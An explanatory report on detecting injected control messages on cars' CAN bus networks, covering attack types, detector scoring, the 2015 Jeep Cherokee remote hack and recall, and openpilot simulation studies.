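# Detecting Injected Control Messages in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles

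## How control messages travel inside a car

Electronic control units, or ECUs, are small computers that each run one of a car's functions, such as the engine, brakes or power steering. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, put the number in a modern car at 70 to 100. The units rely on each other's data. For example, the stability control unit needs the steering angle, which the steering unit measures, and the dashboard needs the speed. The units exchange these values, along with commands, as short messages over an internal network. In most cars the main network is the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus.

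An injected message is one that a device or program sends on this network without authority. An ordinary CAN message carries no proof of its origin, so a control unit that receives a forged steering or braking command may well act on it. Engineers have responded with intrusion detection systems, or detectors, which are hardware or software that monitors the traffic and raises an alert on suspected attacks. Driving software steers and brakes through the same kind of message, so forged messages become a bigger problem as cars do more of the driving.

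Control units first appeared in cars in the 1970s, according to *SoK*, a review of CAN security research by Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025). By the 1980s cars had so many, each with its own wires to the others, that the wiring had become a burden. Bosch released CAN in 1986 to replace these separate wires with one shared line. Nobody outside the car could reach that line at the time, and its designers worried far more about electrical interference than about intruders.

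### One steering command, from camera to steering unit

Lane centering steers a car continuously to keep it in its lane. The Volpe National Transportation Systems Center analysed a generic version for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In that version, sensors locate the lane markings, and a control module computes the path the car should follow, compares it with the car's actual position, and requests a correction from the steering system. Some of the links between these parts run over a vehicle bus such as CAN.

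The chain is easier to see in openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that runs on a device connected to an ordinary car. *How Does openpilot Work?* describes the steps. Images from a road-facing camera go to a neural network, which predicts the path the car should take. A planner turns that path into a curvature, or how sharply the car should turn over the next few seconds. A controller converts the curvature into a target steering angle, and then into CAN commands in the format that car model accepts. The loop runs 100 times a second. The car's steering unit receives the command and turns the wheels.

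The CAN bus carries the command only on the last part of its route. The images don't travel on the bus because sending them would take too long. At CAN's top speed of one megabit per second, a single uncompressed black-and-white picture of a million pixels would take about eight seconds. The controller also needs the car's speed and the current steering wheel angle, and it reads such values from messages that other control units send over the bus. A forger can therefore interfere with either the command on its way to the steering unit or the measurements the software uses to compute it.

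Newer designs move some of this traffic to Ethernet, the networking technology used in offices and data centres. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) describes a shift to layouts in which a few powerful computers use Ethernet to communicate with regional controllers. These designs still tend to use CAN at the edges of the network. In one example from *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026), the cameras use Ethernet while simpler sensors and actuators stay on CAN FD, a faster variant of CAN that carries up to 64 bytes per message. Liu and colleagues expect Ethernet to spread gradually from particular subsystems, but still consider CAN the mainstream network in commercial vehicles.

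### What a message contains, and what it lacks

The two parts of a CAN message that matter to a detector are the identifier, a number that marks the message type, and the data field, which holds at most eight bytes. Engineers pack several signals into the data field, each representing one physical quantity, such as wheel speed or brake pedal position. Messages with the same identifier always carry the same signals in the same layout.

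Every message is broadcast. A unit that measures wheel speed puts the result on the shared line without addressing it to the brakes or the dashboard. Every other unit receives the message and checks its identifier to decide whether to use it.

All the units share one line, so they need a rule for which one transmits first. When two start at the same moment, each sends its message's identifier bit by bit while monitoring the line. A 0 overrides a 1, and a unit that sends a 1 but reads back a 0 stops and tries again once the line is free. The message with the lowest identifier goes through without delay, so designers can reserve low identifiers for urgent messages.

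Most messages also repeat at a fixed interval, whether or not anything has changed. *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data and introduction of the ROAD dataset* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit that reports engine speed, vehicle speed and odometer reading every 0.05 seconds, and the angles of the gas and brake pedals every 0.01 seconds. This regularity makes injected messages easier to detect. If a message that normally arrives 100 times a second arrives 150 times, the extra ones may have been injected.

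Nothing in a message shows which unit sent it. Cho and Shin's *Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* starts from this problem, noting that the identifier conveys only the message's priority and meaning. By convention, each identifier belongs to one unit, but the network does not enforce this. The checksum catches bits flipped by electrical noise, but a forged message has a valid checksum too. *ECUPrint*, by Popa, Groza and colleagues, points out that the J1939 standard for commercial vehicles puts a sender address in every message, though that address can be falsified. Message authentication would let a receiver check the sender using a cryptographic tag, but a message's eight data bytes leave little room for a tag alongside the signals.

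Carmakers keep the layout of the data field secret and vary it between models, so a researcher who records the traffic sees the bits without knowing which ones represent speed. Verma and colleagues say this is why far more detectors examine the timing of messages than the quantities inside them.

### Getting in, and what follows

An intruder first needs a connection to the network. Liu and colleagues divide the routes into physical ones, such as the diagnostic port that mechanics use, and wireless ones, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The connection alone determines little about what the intruder can do.

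An attacker's access to a car's internal messages depends partly on the car's wiring. Some cars have a gateway, a unit that sits between networks and restricts what passes from one to another. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which internal traffic was visible from the diagnostic port on a 2012 model but not on two 2019 models. Access also depends on the software at the entry point. Cho and Shin cite work by Foster and colleagues on a telematics unit, the module that gives a car its cellular connection. An attacker in control of the unit could receive but not send CAN messages with one version of its firmware, and could do both with other versions.

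Cho and Shin distinguish between weakly and fully compromised units. An attacker can listen through a weakly compromised unit or stop it from transmitting, but cannot use it to send forged messages. With a fully compromised unit, the attacker can also send messages at will. Serag and colleagues sorted 150 papers on attacks and defences and took the distinction further. In their account, the route in affects how feasible an attack is, while the depth of control over the unit's communication system determines what the attacker can do. A device wired in during a repair can therefore give an attacker the same powers as a unit taken over by radio.

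A detector on the bus works only at this second stage. It looks for the traffic an intruder causes after getting in, and does nothing to keep the intruder out.

### Fabrication, suspension and masquerade

Cho and Shin distinguished three attacks, and their terms are now widely used. The simplest way to tell them apart is to count messages. For example, a planning computer might send a steering command 100 times a second.

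In a fabrication attack, the attacker sends forged commands alongside the genuine ones. The bus then carries more than 100 commands a second under the same identifier, and the steering unit receives contradictory instructions. This conflict makes the attack harder, because receivers differ in how they handle it and some switch off the affected function. Cruder fabrication attacks flood the bus with high-priority or random messages until normal traffic cannot get through.

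A suspension attack stops the genuine sender from transmitting, so its message count falls to zero. Any unit that depends on the missing values can then malfunction. In Cho and Shin's example, a power steering unit stops reporting the steering wheel angle. The stability control unit needs that angle to detect a loss of traction, so it malfunctions too, even though the attacker has not tampered with it.

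A masquerade attack combines the two by silencing the genuine sender and sending forged messages in its place at the expected times, so the count stays at 100 and there is no conflict. In Cho and Shin's model, the attacker must compromise two units, silencing one and sending the forged messages from the other.

Counting messages can in principle reveal fabrication and suspension, but not masquerade. To catch masquerade, a detector has to examine something else, such as whether the values in the message make sense or whether its electrical characteristics match the usual sender. Research long concentrated on the attacks that are easier to detect. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, cite an earlier review of 42 detection approaches in which 86% of the works focused on fabrication and only 7% on masquerade, though they add that many newer detectors address masquerade.

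Liu and colleagues also use "masquerade" for attacks in which the genuine sender stays active while a forger uses its identifier. Under Cho and Shin's definition, this is fabrication. The distinction matters because a detector that catches fabrication by counting messages may miss a true masquerade, in which the genuine sender is silenced.

### Who has to react

The harm a forged command can do depends partly on whether a person is ready to correct it. The usual scale for this is the six levels defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. A level describes a feature while it is switched on, so the same car may offer a level 2 feature on one stretch of road and a level 3 feature on another.

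| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must react when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stands ready to take over |
| 4, high | System, under limited conditions | System | System |
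| 5, full | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Openpilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, which makes it level 2 automation. The person's role changes sharply at level 3, where they no longer have to supervise but must respond to the system's requests for help and to evident failures in the car. A forged message that the system accepts as real does not trigger such a request, so the person may have no reason to look up until the car behaves strangely. At levels 4 and 5, the passenger has no duty to respond, and the system itself must bring the car to a safe stop.

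The Volpe engineers tried to grade this difference for lane centering using ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronics. It grades hazards, up to a maximum of D, by their severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The hazards ranged from B to D for level 1 systems and for level 2 systems that make sure the driver stays engaged. All of them were graded D for systems where the driver might not be paying attention, including level 2 systems that allow such misuse. The study covered electronic malfunctions, not attacks, but a forged steering command gives the person in the driver's seat the same few seconds to react as one caused by a failed circuit.

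### Scoring a detector

Suppose a test recording holds 10,000 messages, 100 of them injected, and a detector classifies each one. The counts below are invented.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 injected messages | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 normal messages | 99 | 9,801 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of injected messages that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of normal messages that it wrongly flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are right. There were 189 alerts and 90 were right, so precision is about 48%, and slightly more than half of the alarms were false. F1 merges precision and detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

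F1 = 2 × (0.476 × 0.90) / (0.476 + 0.90) ≈ 0.62

A perfect detector would score 1. Accuracy, the share of all messages judged correctly, is 98.9% here, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 99%.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of injected messages in the recording. If half the messages are injected and the same detector keeps its 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, precision rises to 99% and F1 to 0.94, even though the detector has not improved. A low false positive rate, such as the 0.055% Cho and Shin reported for their detector, may still be too high, depending on how many chances for a false alarm arise in a car each day.

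A detector's detection rate also depends on what researchers count. Some score individual messages, while others score short windows of time or whole attacks. A detector that flags one message in a burst of a hundred injected messages has a detection rate of 1% when messages are scored individually, even though it detected the attack.

Mistakes in these counts can spread through later research. Koltai and colleagues tried to reproduce one published detector and found that its results table appeared to swap the number of correctly flagged attacks with the number of correctly passed normal messages. The detector's authors confirmed the inconsistency, but other researchers had already cited the work widely. The same swap in the invented table above would raise precision from 48% to 99% and F1 from 0.62 to 0.99.

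## The 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack and recall

Researchers could control a real car's brakes with injected messages five years before Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles over the problem. In 2010, a team from UC San Diego and the University of Washington connected to a complete car's internal network to see what an attacker with the same access could do. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues summarized the result a year later in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. Someone able to send messages on the car's network could engage or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did, and could override the computers that control the engine.

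Critics objected that this attacker needed a physical connection to the car, and that anyone with such access could cut the brake lines, which takes far less skill. Checkoway and colleagues accepted the criticism as justified. In a UC San Diego press release, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, the 2010 team told owners not to be overly concerned, because the work took real sophistication and they knew of no attackers who were targeting cars. But they wanted carmakers to treat the work as a wake-up call.

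The brake-line comparison fits an attacker with physical access to a single car, but not one who can reach a car from a distance. Checkoway and colleagues tested whether such remote attacks were possible on one mass-production sedan. They grouped the ways in by how close the attacker has to come: through an intermediary such as a mechanic, by short-range radio, or by long-range radio. Each group contained an exploitable weakness that gave them control of the car without touching it. They could also track the car and listen to conversations inside. They did not examine whether the same attacks would work on other models, so other carmakers could still assume their own cars were unaffected.

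The security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek treated remote entry as established and studied what an attacker could do next. Valasek and Miller (2013) reported in *Adventures In Automotive Networks And Control Units* that in some circumstances they could control steering, braking and acceleration on two cars. The cars were a 2010 Toyota Prius and a 2010 Ford Escape, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. Using a laptop connected by cable, the pair made the cars brake suddenly at high speed and steer towards oncoming traffic. Carmakers dismissed the work because it relied on a cable. Miller told the magazine that the pair then "figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely".

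### An unmodified Jeep

The pair first compared many models by how open they were to remote connections, how their internal networks were laid out and what their computers controlled. They published the comparison in IOActive's *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2014), with the caveat that a car that looked vulnerable might be secure. The Jeep Cherokee looked the most hackable, according to PBS.

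Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, described the attack on a 2014 Cherokee. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint warning from the FBI and NHTSA, reported that the car came straight from a dealer and the work took several months. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, wrote that the vehicle only had to be switched on. The owner didn't have to do anything, and the pair could reach any of about 1.4 million vehicles across the United States from Miller's living room.

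On 21 July 2015, WIRED published an account of a demonstration in which its reporter, Andy Greenberg, drove the Jeep on a highway while Miller and Valasek controlled parts of it from miles away. They worked the air conditioning, radio and windshield wipers, then disabled the transmission. The CERT Coordination Center's advisory *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) relays WIRED's report that Greenberg had to stop and restart the car to get the transmission working again. PBS reported that the engine was killed at that point, but the FBI lists engine shutdown only among the low-speed effects, so a disabled transmission is more likely.

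| Effect in 2015 | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Door locks, turn signals, tachometer, radio, heating and cooling, GPS | Any speed | FBI |
| Transmission disabled until restart | Shown on the highway | CERT Coordination Center |
| Engine shut down, brakes disabled | Low speed (5 to 10 mph) | FBI |
| Sudden braking | Lower speeds | CERT Coordination Center |
| Steering | Low speed, and only in reverse | FBI, CERT Coordination Center |

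In 2015 the pair could not steer the Jeep while it was moving forward, and they could not disable its brakes at highway speed. Later retellings tend to omit these limits. Hale (2026), for example, writes in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* that the researchers took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator.

These conditions did not last long. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) reported that Miller and Valasek had sent false messages to the internal network of the same Jeep, this time at high speed. *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* (Fierce Electronics) describes a test in which they turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph. The known remote route was closed by then, and the second demonstration did not show a new way into the vehicle. It did suggest that the speed limits on the 2015 attack reflected how far the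 pair had got more than any safeguard in the Jeep.

### Recall 15V-461

Fiat Chrysler had known of the weakness for a year and a half. According to a chronology that the group's American company gave NHTSA (FCA US, 2015), an outside tester found a potential vulnerability in January 2014, and the radio's supplier immediately began working on improvements. New cars started leaving the factory with them that July, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015, when the company released all the improvements in one update. According to Scientific American, Miller and Valasek contacted the company in October 2014 and told it that they planned to present their research at a conference.

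FCA US first planned a free software update instead of a recall. On 14 July 2015 an internal committee approved the update under an extended warranty, with letters to the affected owners, and the software came out two days later. NHTSA asked for a safety recall on 21 July, the day WIRED's article appeared. By 23 July the mobile carrier had blocked long-distance access to the cars nationwide, which required no action from owners, and the company had filed the recall. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017).

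Whether the cars were defective remained in dispute. The company's committee decided that the vulnerability was not a defect under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act and described the recall as a precaution. However, FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners of some 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokees, opens by stating that the company had decided a safety defect existed. Nothing in the cars had worn out or broken, and any harm would have required an attack. NHTSA still considered the risk unreasonable. In a joint warning with the FBI, it explained that the vulnerability gave access to critical controls, affected a huge number of cars, and was likely to be exploited because the researchers were about to publish most of their work.

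Fiat Chrysler responded with a new version of the physical access objection. In its recall statement, quoted in *Fiat Chrysler announces recall after hackers gain control of moving car* (Costa-Roberts, 2015), the company said that the attack had required "unique and extensive technical knowledge", prolonged physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write code. This is compatible with Miller's account, since the two describe different stages. Developing the attack took months with a car to experiment on, but carrying it out required no physical access to the victim's car. The effort of development does limit who could have done it first, but an attacker only has to develop the attack once to use it on every car with the same radio.

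Costa-Roberts worried that many cars would stay vulnerable because the recall was voluntary. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had dealt with 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, by late October 2015 and 1,397,612, or almost 99%, by July 2017. The 2017 figure includes cars that turned out not to need the fix. Scientific American also mentions a $105 million penalty from the same weeks as the recall, but that was for the company's handling of 23 earlier recalls.

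### No known misuse

FCA US said it knew of no unlawful remote access to any of its vehicles. When NHTSA opened its inquiry on 24 July, its *ODI Resume* (2015) showed no complaints, crashes or injuries, and a single entry under "other" for the researchers' own demonstration. The closing summary in *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004* records that investigators later collected 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them filed after the magazine article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three involved engine stalls and one a sudden acceleration, and NHTSA confirmed none as hacking. It concluded that the fixes appeared to have worked, though NHTSA's *ODI Resume* adds that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

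Miller wrote that the attack left almost no forensic trace, so an investigator working from owners' complaints might struggle to tell a stall caused by an attack from any other. Forged steering or braking would be harder to overlook, and no report in the file described the steering and braking effects that the researchers had demonstrated, so it is reasonable to think that nobody used the weakness to interfere with those controls on any scale. Quieter misuse is harder to rule out because the cars kept no useful record of it.

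### Whether the car could have noticed

The Jeep raised no alarm during the research, although Miller counted hundreds of successful attacks on it and dozens of occasions when the pair replaced the software in a control unit. It sent no report to Chrysler and took no significant defensive action. The CERT Coordination Center noted that Fiat Chrysler's vehicles had safety systems that mitigated this kind of attack without completely preventing it. Such systems may limit what a forged command can do, but they don't alert anyone that it was forged. The company's recall report listed any warning that might occur as "not reported", and the company told Grand Cherokee owners that a crash could have happened without warning.

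The pair's 2013 paper on the Prius and the Escape had already proposed a mechanism for detecting the attacks it described. Those attacks either used message types that a car does not normally send while someone is driving, or flooded the network with ordinary messages, which disrupts their regular timing. A device on the bus could watch for both signs. This approach suits fabrication attacks, but a masquerade would give the device much less evidence to detect.

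In 2019, Miller returned to detection and said more about what should happen after an alert. He argued that no carmaker can make a car impossible to hack, so cars should also detect attacks and respond to them. They could warn the driver or automatically switch off advanced features that are especially easy to manipulate. NHTSA also described security in layers, including responses that keep the driver able to control the car after a successful hack, and it was funding research on intrusion detection. Neither the pair's proposal nor Miller's later advice is a demonstrated defence. Miller could not find out how many manufacturers had any anomaly detection on the CAN bus, and he doubted that they shared this information even with each other.

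His other recommendations concern the steps before a message reaches the bus. Control units should verify new software before accepting it, and carmakers should separate the networks inside the car. He doubts that he and Valasek would have affected the driving controls if the Jeep had verified new software this way.

### Where the weaknesses are now

The Jeep's weakness was in its built-in radio, but reported weaknesses since then have increasingly been outside the car. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 automotive software vulnerabilities from January 2022 to September 2024, drawn mainly from the US National Vulnerability Database, and compared them with research on 2010 to 2019. Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, reports that external applications had the largest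 share, 36.2%, ahead of chip systems and embedded software at 23.5% and telematics at 14.8%. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car*, the share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, reports that about 45% of the 413 had a high severity rating.

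The apps' share of reported flaws can triple without the car itself becoming any safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers report 100 flaws inside cars and 14 in apps in one period, then 100 and 56 in the next. The apps' share rises from 12% to 36%. Carmakers have also added many apps and online services since 2010, and more software has more flaws to find. Embedded software and telematics together still account for slightly more of the 413 than external applications do.

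A reported flaw does not mean that a car has been hacked. Only 17 automotive vulnerabilities from the study period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Basu told Öz that the findings do not mean that every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to the driving controls. The data also cannot show what share of cars an attacker could hack, and public databases depend on what people look for and choose to disclose. For *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) instead collected 649 verified vulnerabilities through hands-on tests of 48 models.

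How an app or cloud flaw affects a car's internal network depends on what an intruder does with it. Intruders are often after data. *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* (Delaryd, 2026) describes how it emerged in December 2024 that location and contact details from about 800,000 Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda electric cars had been open on the internet for months. No forged message crossed any car's CAN bus, so a detector of injected messages would have had nothing to flag.

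An intruder who wants to affect the driving still has to get a command onto the internal network, wherever the first flaw was. Basu advises keeping driving systems strictly separate from entertainment and other connected systems, and the CERT Coordination Center gave carmakers much the same advice in 2015. If that separation fails, the forged messages appear on the bus as they did in the Jeep, and a detector there has the same chance of catching them whether the intruder started from a radio or a phone app. Attacks are harder to detect when they use a remote service that is authorized to send the car commands, such as one that unlocks the doors. If an intruder takes over the owner's account, the request travels through the proper channel and a genuine control unit puts a genuine message on the bus, so a detector that looks for injected messages has no basis for flagging it.

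## The openpilot experiments and the argument for detection before automation

When Miller and Valasek interfered with the Jeep, Andy Greenberg had his hands on the wheel and knew they would do something. A person whose car steers itself has less reason to pay attention and may get no warning. Researchers have run openpilot in simulators to estimate how much time such a person would have to react.

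### Altered commands in a simulated car

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, connected openpilot's control software to CARLA, a driving simulator, to test what could happen once malicious software was already running in a car. They assumed this software could read the car's speed and position and change openpilot's commands on their way to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

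In each run the car cruised at 60 mph and approached another car that started 50, 70 or 100 metres ahead. There were four scenarios: the car in front held 35 mph, held 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35, or sped up from 35 to 50. The researchers tried six alterations: acceleration, braking, steering left, steering right, and steering combined with either acceleration or braking. They repeated each combination of distance, scenario and alteration 20 times, for a total of 1,440 runs of 50 seconds each. The malicious software acted when the car was already in a position where a wrong command would be dangerous. The altered commands stayed within the limits that openpilot sets for its own commands.

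A simulated driver, more observant than most real ones, supervised the car. It noticed every openpilot alert and any speed more than 10% above the cruising speed. It also noticed braking, acceleration or steering beyond set limits, even if it lasted only a hundredth of a second. The driver acted 2.5 seconds after noticing any of these, and the attack then stopped.

Zhou and colleagues counted a hazard when the car came too close to the one in front, slowed to a stop with nothing ahead of it, or left its lane. Hazards occurred in 1,201 runs (83.4%). Openpilot raised an alert in only four runs (0.3%), and its forward collision warning never came on. The driver prevented only one hazard.

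| Altered command (240 runs each) | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 160 | 160 | 5.0 s |
| Braking | 231 | 0 | 2.8 s |
| Steering left | 90 | 1 | 1.3 s |
| Steering right | 240 | 240 | 1.4 s |
| Acceleration and steering | 240 | 240 | 1.5 s |
| Braking and steering | 240 | 0 | 2.8 s |

The 83.4% figure includes 471 hazards from the two braking rows, which had no accidents. Accidents happened in 641 runs, or 44.5%. Steering right looks far worse than steering left because the car started in a lane close to the right-hand guardrail, on a road that curved left. The simulated openpilot also kept its lane poorly. With no attack, it crossed a lane line about 0.46 times a second on average, though no hazard or accident followed. A car that already weaves is probably easier to push out of its lane, so the steering figures may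 be too high for a real car.

Attack timing mattered a great deal. In 14,400 further runs, the researchers altered commands at random moments for random durations, and hazards followed in 39.8%. Openpilot raised alerts in 22.6% of those runs.

The simulation had no automatic emergency braking, no encryption and no intrusion detection. It also left out the checks in Panda, the device that connects openpilot to a real car, though the researchers kept the altered commands within Panda's limits too. The results therefore show what can happen when nothing catches an altered command, but not how often a detector would have caught one.

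### What a driver is worth as a fallback

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the human fallback more carefully, though with a different kind of attack. The team, which included several of the 2022 researchers, ran a newer version of openpilot in another simulator, MetaDrive. Adversarial patches are printed patterns on the road, or on the back of the car ahead, that make a neural network misjudge what it sees. The researchers reproduced this effect by directly changing the distance or road curvature that the network predicted, which made openpilot itself send wrong commands. Nobody forged a message, so the study has no bearing on detectors of injected messages, but it does show how much a person can correct when a car starts to drive wrongly.

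With no safety mechanism switched on, every run with a fault ended in an accident. The researchers then switched on the simulated driver alone and varied its reaction time from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds, with 360 runs at each setting (120 for each type of fault). The table gives the share of accidents that the driver prevented.

| Reaction time | Wrong distance | Wrong steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
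| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

The columns don't fall smoothly, and with 120 runs behind each figure, a gap of four or five points may be chance. The fall in the steering column, from 77.5% to 40%, is too large to be chance. Even the fastest driver failed in more than a fifth of the steering runs. Some failures may have had little to do with the driver, because even without any fault, openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

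A driver with the same 2.5-second delay prevented roughly half of the accidents in the 2025 steering runs but almost none in 2022. The comparison is loose because the simulators and attacks differed, but the drivers also watched for different things. The 2022 driver looked for abrupt commands and excessive speed. The 2025 driver also reacted when the car came within half a metre of a lane line or too close to the car ahead, and so could respond to the effects of an altered command that looked ordinary, which the 2022 driver would miss.

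Both simulated drivers were supervising, as level 2 requires. Level 3 does not require supervision, and applying even the bottom row of the table to a level 3 user who is reading would be optimistic.

### The premises

The argument for detection before automation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Control units accept commands without proof of who sent them.
2. Good perception and planning do not help if someone replaces the command afterwards.
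3. Above level 2, no human is watching the road.
4. So the car itself must be able to tell when a command is not its own, and it must be able to do this reliably before anyone trusts it with the driving.

The first premise holds for most cars on the road, because an ordinary CAN message carries no proof of its sender. *A survey of learning-based intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle networks* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which thieves tampered with the front of a Toyota RAV4 belonging to the security researcher Ian Tabor and reached its bus through exposed wiring. They then injected messages that let them into the car and started the engine. *Charlie Miller* (McLellan, 2019) reports that in October 2019 Miller was still telling audiences that nobody had hacked a car except in research. The thieves wanted to steal the RAV4, not crash it, but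 the case shows that criminals will inject messages when they can profit from it.

The second premise depends on how self-driving cars are built. McLellan reports that, according to Miller, these cars resemble openpilot in that their self-driving computers use Ethernet and a bridge connects them to the CAN bus that controls the brakes, steering and acceleration. A better neural network does not protect that bus. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), filtering may reduce the effect of a sensing error, but a malicious command to an actuator can cause a collision immediately.

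Perception can help reveal a problem even after a command has left the planner. Suppose openpilot commands a straight course and the camera shows the car drifting right. The planner will command a correction to the left, but the correction travels the same route as the first command, so an intruder who can replace one can replace the other. The mismatch between the commanded course and the car's actual course is still evidence that something is wrong. Zhou and colleagues mention defences that use this kind of evidence and accept that such defences might have weakened their attack.

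The third premise accurately describes the SAE levels, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. In the 2022 runs, steering right produced a hazard after 1.4 seconds on average, while the supervising driver needed 2.5 seconds to act, so the driver was already too slow to help at level 2. If the argument is sound, it already applies to lane centering in cars that people own today. Removing the supervisor matters more when the danger builds slowly. Altered acceleration took about five seconds to produce a hazard, long enough for an attentive person to brake if something draws their attention to it.

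More cars will soon have nobody in that role. A UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The conclusion follows from these three premises only if we also assume that nothing else would stop a forged command from doing harm and that the car could do something useful after detecting one. Both assumptions are open to challenge.

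### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Detection researchers often describe the danger in strong terms. According to *Long Short-Term Memory Neural Networks for False Information Attack Detection* (2019), failing to detect false messages in real time can cause crashes, injuries and death in safety-critical applications. This doesn't show that detection would be enough to prevent such harm, or that carmakers should wait for it before automating driving.

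Claims about detectors tend to be milder. Althunayyan and colleagues call them a "promising approach". Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, give anomaly detection "an important role" in keeping automated cars safe, and they call for research that measures how detectors perform in vehicles on the road. Miller wanted detection alongside prevention. These views support having a detector, but the claim that a car should not drive itself until its detector is reliable is considerably stronger and needs its own defence.

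The published material on standards for automated driving doesn't supply an argument for detection before automation. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of level 3 and level 4 systems and, according to its scope statement, "outlines cybersecurity considerations". Its contents list puts cybersecurity monitoring among the tasks of the operating phase, alongside maintenance and crash handling. An earlier ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, had a part on minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring a car into a safe state when it cannot keep driving normally.

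Carmakers and suppliers also wrote their own framework. One of its principles, according to Autocar Pro's *Eleven auto majors draft first-ever framework for safe automated driving systems*, is that companies should take steps to protect the automated driving system from security threats. A company could satisfy that principle with a good gateway and no detector. These documents are voluntary, unlike the legal requirements, chiefly UN Regulation No. 155.

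### What a delay costs

A car must recognise a forged command quickly, because at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) it travels 0.75 metres in 25 milliseconds and 75 metres in 2.5 seconds.

| Delay | Example | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 milliseconds | A fast detector | 0.75 m |
| 1 second | A detector that judges traffic in one-second blocks | 30 m |
| 1.4 seconds | Average time to a hazard when steering right, 2022 study | 42 m |
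| 2.5 seconds | The simulated driver's reaction | 75 m |

If a steering command repeats 100 times a second, the fast detector sees only two or three of them in 25 milliseconds. A detector that waits for more messages will have better evidence but less time to act on it.

The distances ahead also understate the problem with steering, because a car has much less room at its sides. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If a forged command turns the car just one degree off course, it moves sideways at about 0.52 metres per second (30 × sin 1°) and reaches the lane line in 1.7 seconds. At two degrees it takes less than a second. A person who needs 2.5 seconds is too late in both cases, while a detector that needs 25 milliseconds is done after the car has moved a centimetre or two sideways.

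After detecting an injected message, the car still has to choose a response and carry it out. Braking from 30 metres per second at 3.5 metres per second squared, the strongest braking openpilot allows itself, takes 8.6 seconds and 129 metres. Detecting the message in 25 milliseconds instead of 50 hardly changes the total stopping distance. Whether the response begins automatically or waits for a person matters much more.

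A car under attack cannot wait for its manufacturer to respond. In *REACT*, Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues (2024) describe the vehicle security operations centre, a team of experts that analyses data from all of a manufacturer's connected cars. They cite a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that responding to a highly critical attack could take days or even weeks.

### Doing without detection

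If every steering and braking command carried a cryptographic tag, and control units ignored any command without a valid one, an intruder who lacked the key could not turn the wheels with forged commands. The car would stay in its lane even without a detector for injected messages, though a flood of messages could still block the bus.

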